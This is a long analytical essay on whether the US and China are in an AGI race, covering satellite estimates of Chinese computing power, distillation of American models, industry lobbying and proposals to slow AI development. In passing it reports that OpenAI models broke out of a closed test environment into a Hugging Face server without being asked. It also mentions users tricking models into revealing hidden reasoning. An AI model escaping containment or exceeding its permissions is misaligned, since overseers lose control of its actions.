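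3. **Work out the power from the cooling.** Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. Analysts multiply that figure by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat that does not come from the computers. This gave 286 megawatts for the four buildings.
4. **Check which buildings are running.** Water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that three of them were. The fourth showed no signs of operation.
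5. **Work out the chips from the power.** Analysts divide the computing equipment's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server. To decide which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye looked at what Huawei had been selling four months before each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
6. **Convert to a common unit.** Each 910C does about 0.76 times as much work as an Nvidia H100. The total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

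Cottier and Bye then checked whether the answer was plausible. It would mean Horinger held about 11 percent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, a large but believable share for one site.

Estimating computing capacity from cooling equipment resembles the method behind the bomber gap, when analysts estimated Soviet bomber production from a factory's floor space. Both methods measure how much a building could support, which may be more than it currently does. If cooling were installed before the racks were filled, the estimate would make China look stronger than it is. But cooling is more closely tied to chips than floor space was to bombers, and analysts can now check their estimates against chip sales, while the Air Force had no such check.

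Epoch AI has also tested the method. In the two cases where it obtained a site's true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact, and in other cases its model gave between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figure. Epoch adjusted the model to fit some of these data, so the results somewhat overstate its accuracy. Epoch thinks 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its analysts can also misread a picture. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, and later learned they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

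Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that analysts can estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". This is truer of sites in the United States, where companies file permits that list their generators and sometimes include blueprints. Epoch had six sources to compare for a site in Texas. For Horinger, in China, the high end of the estimated capacity range is about four times the low end.

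Analysts also miss sites altogether, which makes China look weaker than it is. Epoch AI estimates that its database, which initially focused on the United States, covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Small data centres attract little attention, and some large ones have no visible cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis, which does similar work, sells its data privately, and that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images.

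National totals are less certain than estimates for single sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) say in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own estimate, so they have some reason to emphasise the disagreement. Their total for China, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is 24 gigawatts for data centres of every kind, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States.

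For AI chips alone, ChinaTalk added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and foreign rentals, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A day later, a colleague estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their work and got 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk admits that the second method involved a lot of guessing. A similar coincidence gave false support to the forecast of 500 Soviet bombers.

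### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Satellite pictures don't show who is using a data centre. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and the building will look the same as if a local bank were using it. A count of the chips inside China therefore makes the country look weaker than it is, and so does a count that misses smuggled chips.

Everlyn and colleagues expect China's biggest internet companies to be leasing nearly 4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity abroad by 2029, twice as much as in 2026, not counting the hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western cloud companies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign computing power at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 1 million figure and ChinaTalk's total are both about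 right, more than a third of the computing power that Chinese companies use is abroad.

But counting rented chips as simply Chinese makes China look stronger than it is, because Washington can try to cut off access to them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 attempts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. It also requires one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

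The rule may also change how much Washington can see. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted a "window into the activities of Chinese tech companies" among the benefits of leaving cloud rentals unregulated. ChinaTalk, however, argued that the government could not know how China was using the rented chips unless cloud companies had to identify their customers. Licence applications might supply some of that information. But if Chinese companies move the work to Huawei chips at home, they may have less computing power, and outsiders may find it harder to tell how much they have.

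### Distillation

Companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute between the United States and China is about training a model on answers from a competitor's model, on a large scale and without permission.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways to use a stronger model:

- It can write new practice problems and worked examples, which are valuable because good training text is running short.
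- It can reveal its step-by-step reasoning, which the weaker model then learns to imitate. American companies usually hide this reasoning, but users can sometimes trick a model into showing it.
- It can clean a training set by removing duplicates and subtle mistakes.
- It can mark the weaker model's attempts at hard problems, such as converting a large program from one language to another, so that the weaker model learns which approaches work.

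None of this requires stealing the stronger model's parameters. The copier gets some of that model's skills, particularly the ones it asks about most, but not the chips it needs to train and run its own model. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said on the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." Chhabra also said that distillation keeps the copier behind the frontier.

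Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published evidence of such campaigns in early 2026. According to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

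The US government soon joined in the accusations. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, told senators in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A response from Fudan University in Shanghai said the accusations showed American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. That may well be so, but American unease doesn't explain the traffic that the companies recorded.

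The reports make a good case that Chinese companies queried American models on a very large scale and tried to hide it. Some people in China have said similar things. CNAS quotes a Fudan researcher who wants Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. Outsiders cannot inspect the companies' records, and each American company sees only the activity on its own platform, so the true volume could be much larger.

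The reports do not show how much better the Chinese models became. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1. CNAS says that even a third of the Claude material would be "orders of magnitude" larger, but these estimates put it at 8 to 21 times as large. That is still a lot of text, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of it they used, or how well. CNAS argues that such capable firms would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation did not help them. That inference is reasonable, but it gives little indication of whether the benefit is two weeks or a year.

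Measuring the benefit of distillation properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the American outputs and once without. Analysts have neither the original model nor the data, and CNAS puts the cost of such an experiment at hundreds of millions of dollars. Just Security adds that the gain probably varies by skill and model. Elbaum calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing gap on Arena, but the narrowing would look the same if Chinese engineers had simply improved.

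Test results also fit both explanations. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as programming and are further behind on abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skills are easier to copy, or because Chinese companies focused their limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

A measured lag therefore shows how good China's models are, but if distillation helps much, it makes Chinese developers look more capable on their own than they are. This matters a great deal for forecasting how China would fare if American companies slowed down, but hardly at all for defending a computer network, since a hacking skill that a model learned by copying works as well as any other. Even if Chinese companies lost all access to American models, they would keep what they have already gained, and could train their next models on their current ones and on each other's.

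### Models that nobody outside can test

Tests of public models miss the ones companies haven't released. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). If so, comparing public models makes China look closer to the American frontier than it is. Outsiders learn about unreleased models only occasionally, as when OpenAI disclosed that summer that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken out of a closed test environment and into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

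Chinese companies may also have stronger models than they publish, which would make China look weaker than it is. They have fewer chips than American companies and have kept releasing models that compete with the best public ones. This suggests that the gap between their private and public models is smaller than in America, though that is only an inference. Chhabra expects Beijing to worry eventually about what openly released models can do, including to China's own infrastructure. If Beijing then stopped the releases, outsiders would lose their best source of evidence.

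In 1961 McNamara at least knew how many missiles the United States had, whereas a member of the public comparing American and Chinese AI today may be wrong about both.

### Who supplies the numbers

Singh argues that only the AI laboratories can tell who leads, so everyone else has to rely on figures from parties that benefit from them. This fairly describes some of the evidence. American companies supplied the distillation records, and Chhabra's estimate that the lead would be about 18 months without distillation rests on information that only insiders have.

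It is wrong about published models. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, do not sell AI, and neither has to take a Chinese developer's word for what a model can do. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, so it is useful that the British institute reached a similar result on hacking. A Chinese developer that thought either body had tested its model unfairly could rerun the tests and publish any difference. During the missile gap, the public could not check any of the armed services' figures.

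Independent testing also shows that an interested party can be roughly right. Chhabra's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead was obviously useful politically, but CAISI's figure of eight months falls within that range.

### How large an error could be

Outsiders could easily miss an error of two or three times in ChinaTalk's total of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China, but they would almost certainly notice one on the scale of the missile gap. The February 1960 forecast of Soviet launchers was 35 times too high. If ChinaTalk's total were too high by the same factor, all of China would have about 77,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than the central estimate for the Horinger site alone. If the total were 35 times too low, the missing chips would fill more than 1,000 sites the size of Horinger.

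Outsiders are more likely to make a very large error about a Chinese model or training method than about a data centre. Epoch AI thinks the cooling equipment of a large data centre is hard to hide, so a secret Chinese site as big as America's largest would probably be discovered. But by Epoch's estimates, a site like Horinger could have trained Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in a day or two, and nobody could distinguish that work from any other by satellite. A Chinese laboratory that found a much better training method could surprise everyone without building anything new.

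Corrections come faster than they did in the Cold War. The missile gap took almost four years to disappear, while Cottier and Bye published their estimate on 12 November 2026, about three months after the satellite pictures they used were taken on 18 August. Corrections may also need to come faster now, because a three-month delay is half of a six-month lead.

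## What belief in a race brings about, and who gains from it

Satellite photographs showed in September 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, but the United States kept adding missiles for another six years. If the claim of an AGI race is also false, its effects could continue after it is disproved.

### What the missile gap left behind

When the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, the United States had a few dozen ICBMs. By the end of 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs and another 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

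Eisenhower had started much of this. He ordered the Minuteman ICBM and the Polaris submarine, and planned a fleet of 19 submarines. Kennedy enlarged the programme. In March 1961, seven weeks after his own Defense Secretary, McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, Kennedy asked Congress for 29 submarines and for twice the capacity to build Minutemen.

According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest*, the Air Force wanted 3,000 Minuteman missiles, while two White House advisers thought 450 would do. In Halberstam's account, McNamara agreed with the advisers but asked for nearly 1,000 because he thought Congress would not accept less. Desmond Ball, who wrote a detailed study of the build-up, also concluded that the numbers owed more to politics in Washington than to calculations about the Soviet Union. Kennedy had campaigned on American weakness, which made it awkward for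 him to ask for a small force. In 1967 McNamara said that with better information about Soviet plans, the country "would not have needed to build as large a nuclear arsenal".

A smaller programme had more dangerous results. After Sputnik, Washington offered its allies medium-range missiles as a stopgap until American ICBMs were ready. Fifteen of these, called Jupiters, became operational in Turkey in 1962, after the gap they were meant to cover had proved not to exist. That October, Kennedy secretly promised to remove them as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba partly to offset American superiority, although historians disagree about how much this mattered to him compared with defending Cuba.

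They also disagree about what caused the larger Soviet build-up, from 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962 to about 1,500 ten years later. McNamara thought it was partly a reaction to the American one. Harold Brown, a later Defense Secretary, was more sceptical, and said of the Soviets, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to skip their clumsy first ICBM and wait for its successor, so a bigger force was probably coming anyway. The American build-up and the humiliation in Cuba may well have made the Soviet build-up larger or faster, but nobody can say by how much.

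### The race against a German atomic bomb

The 2022 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that warned of mistaken sprints used the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb as its other example. This fear was much better founded than the fear of a missile gap. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and the main source of heavy water, in Norway. The Allies had little idea what Germany was doing with these advantages, and a German bomb might have decided the war.

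In June 1942 Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, and the Germans settled for modest research on a reactor. That same summer the US Army took charge of the American bomb project. The Americans now had almost no competition, but they did not learn this until late 1944, when a scientific intelligence team read captured papers in Strasbourg. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project once the fear of a German bomb no longer justified it. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs on Japan.

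People who believe in the AGI race can reasonably cite the 1942 decision to build the atomic bomb in support of their view. When a rival's success would be disastrous and nobody can see what the rival is doing, even a modest chance of that success can justify a crash programme. The argument is weaker for AI in 2026, because outsiders can test China's published models and estimate its computing power. The bomb project also created a new rival, because Soviet spies copied its design and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

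### How companies have used the race claim

Liu's article in Transformer draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The paper traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to win contracts, shape export controls and resist regulation.

One early example is Sam Altman's reported claim to intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. The New Yorker account, which Transformer cites, depends on what officials remembered, but no such Chinese project has come to light.

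When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook in 2018 about the misuse of its users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that his notes for the hearing included an answer to any proposal to break up the company, which was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese firms. Zuckerberg was not talking about AGI, but the argument that regulating an American company helps China was already in use before the AGI race claim raised its stakes.

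Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, used the argument again in 2024. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. It warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

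Google also asked Washington to override state laws on advanced models. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, urged the government to "identify and eliminate" barriers to rapid deployment.

The phrase "compute gap", which Lovely noticed in a 2024 talk by OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sounds very like "missile gap". By the available counts of AI supercomputers, America had several times as much computing power as China. It also had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union when Kennedy took office.

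Abiri calls the reasoning behind such lobbying the "Regulation Sacrifice". It assumes that every extra month of speed helps national security more than removing any risk through oversight would. This is right only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, regulation slows companies appreciably, and the benefit of the extra speed outweighs the added danger. Abiri disputes all three, and argues against the first that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. That figure is from Arena, so it is weak evidence about the most dangerous abilities. The objection about regulation is stronger, because many people who cite the race never say how many months a particular rule would delay American companies. A requirement to publish a safety plan and a ban on large training runs would have very different effects on an American lead.

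It is harder to show that the lobbying worked. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection in the veto message was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

The clearest success came a year later, on 21 May 2026, when the White House called off President Trump's signing of an order to set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before their release. It did so about three hours before the ceremony, according to Lawfare. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, the former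 White House AI adviser, had spoken to him in the previous day or so. An official said Sacks had "derailed it".

A president can use a race to argue for a policy whether the country is ahead or behind. Kennedy cited a supposed Soviet lead to argue for more missiles, and Trump cited an American lead to argue for less oversight.

### What can be learned from a speaker's interests

If a company benefits from belief in a race, that is a reason to give its statements about China little weight, but it is not evidence that China is not racing. The Army and Navy's missile forecasts also served the two services' interests, and those forecasts were the closest to the truth.

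Opponents of the race claim also have interests. A chip seller such as Nvidia does better if Washington believes AGI is far off and the contest is about market share. Nvidia calls the chip controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". When Washington began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the company took a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The Trump administration later let some sales resume, which annoyed many of Washington's security experts (Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025).

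Anthropic has the opposite interest, because tighter chip controls would hurt the Chinese companies whose cheap open models compete with its own. Its paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028 argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they have a substantial advantage in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win, and each recommends the policy that suits its business. Their interests may help explain those recommendations, but they don't show which policy is right.

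People's interests also don't always predict what they say. Liu's article names the foundation once called Open Philanthropy as a funder of two of the research groups that helped persuade the Biden administration to restrict chips. The article also discloses that the foundation is the main funder of Transformer, which published one of the longest attacks on the race claim.

### The dispute over slowing down

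In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei used the letter's wording in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for AI capabilities to advance more slowly.

This was a large change from 2023, when Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. He now thought a pause then would have been of little use anyway, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He believed the situation was different now because AI had begun to speed up its own development noticeably that summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared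 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others can check whether they keep their promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
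3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei did not reject the race claim. He also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Stronger controls would protect the American lead while American companies used some of it to work on safety. In 2024, Aschenbrenner had proposed using a lead in a similar way.

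Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably, but objects that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. A leading company does have a reason to want everyone to slow down together. But on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Because the delay put Anthropic at some disadvantage, it is fairly good evidence that he meant what he said about the risks, though it has no bearing on what China is doing.

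The most common objection was that China would win. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Vagle made the missile gap comparison in reply to this kind of argument.

The objection depends partly on the size of the American lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Most independent tests suggest four to eight months. If every American company had waited six weeks while Chinese companies carried on as usual, the delay would have used up about a sixth to a third of that smaller lead. Only Anthropic waited, so the reduction in the American lead and the benefit to safety were probably both much smaller.

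Longer delays are harder to judge, because Chinese companies learn from American models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and less to steal. If American companies stopped while Chinese ones continued at a fraction *k* of their usual pace, a lead of *L* months would last *L*/*k* months. A six-month lead would last a year if Chinese companies fell to half speed.

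Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Americans had a six-month lead and stopped for two years, they would avoid falling behind only if Chinese progress fell to a quarter of its usual rate. Nobody has measured this fraction, *k*, but a lack of American models seems unlikely to reduce it that far on its own. Amodei wants to slow progress rather than stop it, which would use up the lead more gradually, and he is counting on tighter chip controls to slow China further.

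Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even two years would be too short. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, more time than any American lead would provide, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should pause first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still seems determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume development, but go as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

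Both accept that China could overtake the United States if the US stopped for long enough. They disagree about how much time safety work needs and whether Beijing would make a deal. Evidence that China is well behind would make a short slowdown safer, but Lifland's longer one would need Chinese agreement even if the US lead were twice as large.

### Whether the claim could make itself true

A claim that two governments are racing to build AGI may persuade a government that was not racing to start. Joseph Alsop's columns about 1,500 Soviet missiles, by contrast, did not add any missiles to the Soviet arsenal.

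Rendall and colleagues build their case on the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. If both governments come to believe that the first superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage, neither can ignore the other's progress. China does not yet seem to be racing, they argue, but may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. The United States would then face three dangers:

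- **It could lose.** A race that America provoked would have no guaranteed winner.
- **It could cause a war.** AI power is hard to measure, so each side might think it would win, or fear that it was about to fall hopelessly behind. Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict to start. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over harmless-looking research, but think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself.
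- **Both countries could lose control of AI.** Each would have less time for safety research, more reason for secrecy and a temptation to loosen restraints. Officials who saw defeat as intolerable might knowingly accept a substantial chance of catastrophe.

They give much more detailed support for the dangers of a race than for the claim that American talk would start one. Contributors to a Cambridge collection similarly argue that the accuracy of the arms-race framing matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling (Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*).

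In July 2025 Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is racing for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, but talk of a race could plausibly do harm this way, by weakening the people in Beijing who would oppose one.

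China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The ministry treated a company chief's personal essay as if it were government policy, and it had its own reasons to complain about a proposal for tighter chip controls. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher, told the state-owned Global Times that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

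These reactions show resentment and suspicion, but not that Beijing has started to race. In 2023, Chinese diplomats were already accusing an unnamed developed country of seeking technological hegemony. Abiri finds a milder version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing, where officials that year dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept strict rules on content and security. They were trying to help Chinese companies compete, and might have made the same change without any American talk of AGI.

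The chip controls have had a clearer effect than talk of a race. They made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and Chinese developers responded with more efficient models and software. Beijing would have had much the same reason to want its own chips even if Washington had never mentioned AGI. During the Cold War, weapons and humiliations also seem to have provoked rivals more than newspaper columns did. An American Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke China much more than the 2024 report that recommended one.

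American officials and companies have talked loudly about a race since at least 2024, and China still has not visibly concentrated its resources on AGI. This counts against the idea that talk alone can start a race. But governments can take years to react, and China may respond only once American AI looks frightening.

Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research with China even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too. People who believe in the race could also accept sharing safety research, provided the shared methods did not make Chinese systems much more capable.

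### What winning would consist of

In 2024, Gwern asked what the United States would do after reaching AGI first. That question is more pressing if racing is dangerous, because a country should know what it would gain by taking the risk.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a similar question about Amodei's essay. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities the leader must be ahead in, by how much and for how long. It is also unclear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, allies and logistics still matter. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, Bauschard sees little reason to assume the United States would still control it.

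Sacks avoids these difficulties by saying that America wins if the world runs on American technology. That goal is coherent, but a country can pursue it by selling good products and does not need to reach AGI first.

Aschenbrenner answers that the winner would offer its rivals a settlement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that for this to work, China would have to let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or be weak enough for America to disarm it with tolerable losses. Leaders in Washington would also have to want a safety agreement once they no longer needed one.

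The United States has won such a race before, and it had no acceptable way to stop its rival from catching up. From 1945 it was the only country with atomic bombs. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and America would eventually give up its weapons, but the Soviet Union refused. A few prominent Americans suggested attacking before the Soviets could build a bomb. Truman did not, and the American monopoly ended in 1949.

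Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would give the winner far more power than a small stock of atomic bombs, and would help the winner keep its lead. Superintelligence might make a rival's weapons useless without killing anyone, and so be easier to use than the bomb. But a president would still have to decide whether to disarm a nuclear-armed China by force, with a system that nobody had tested in war.
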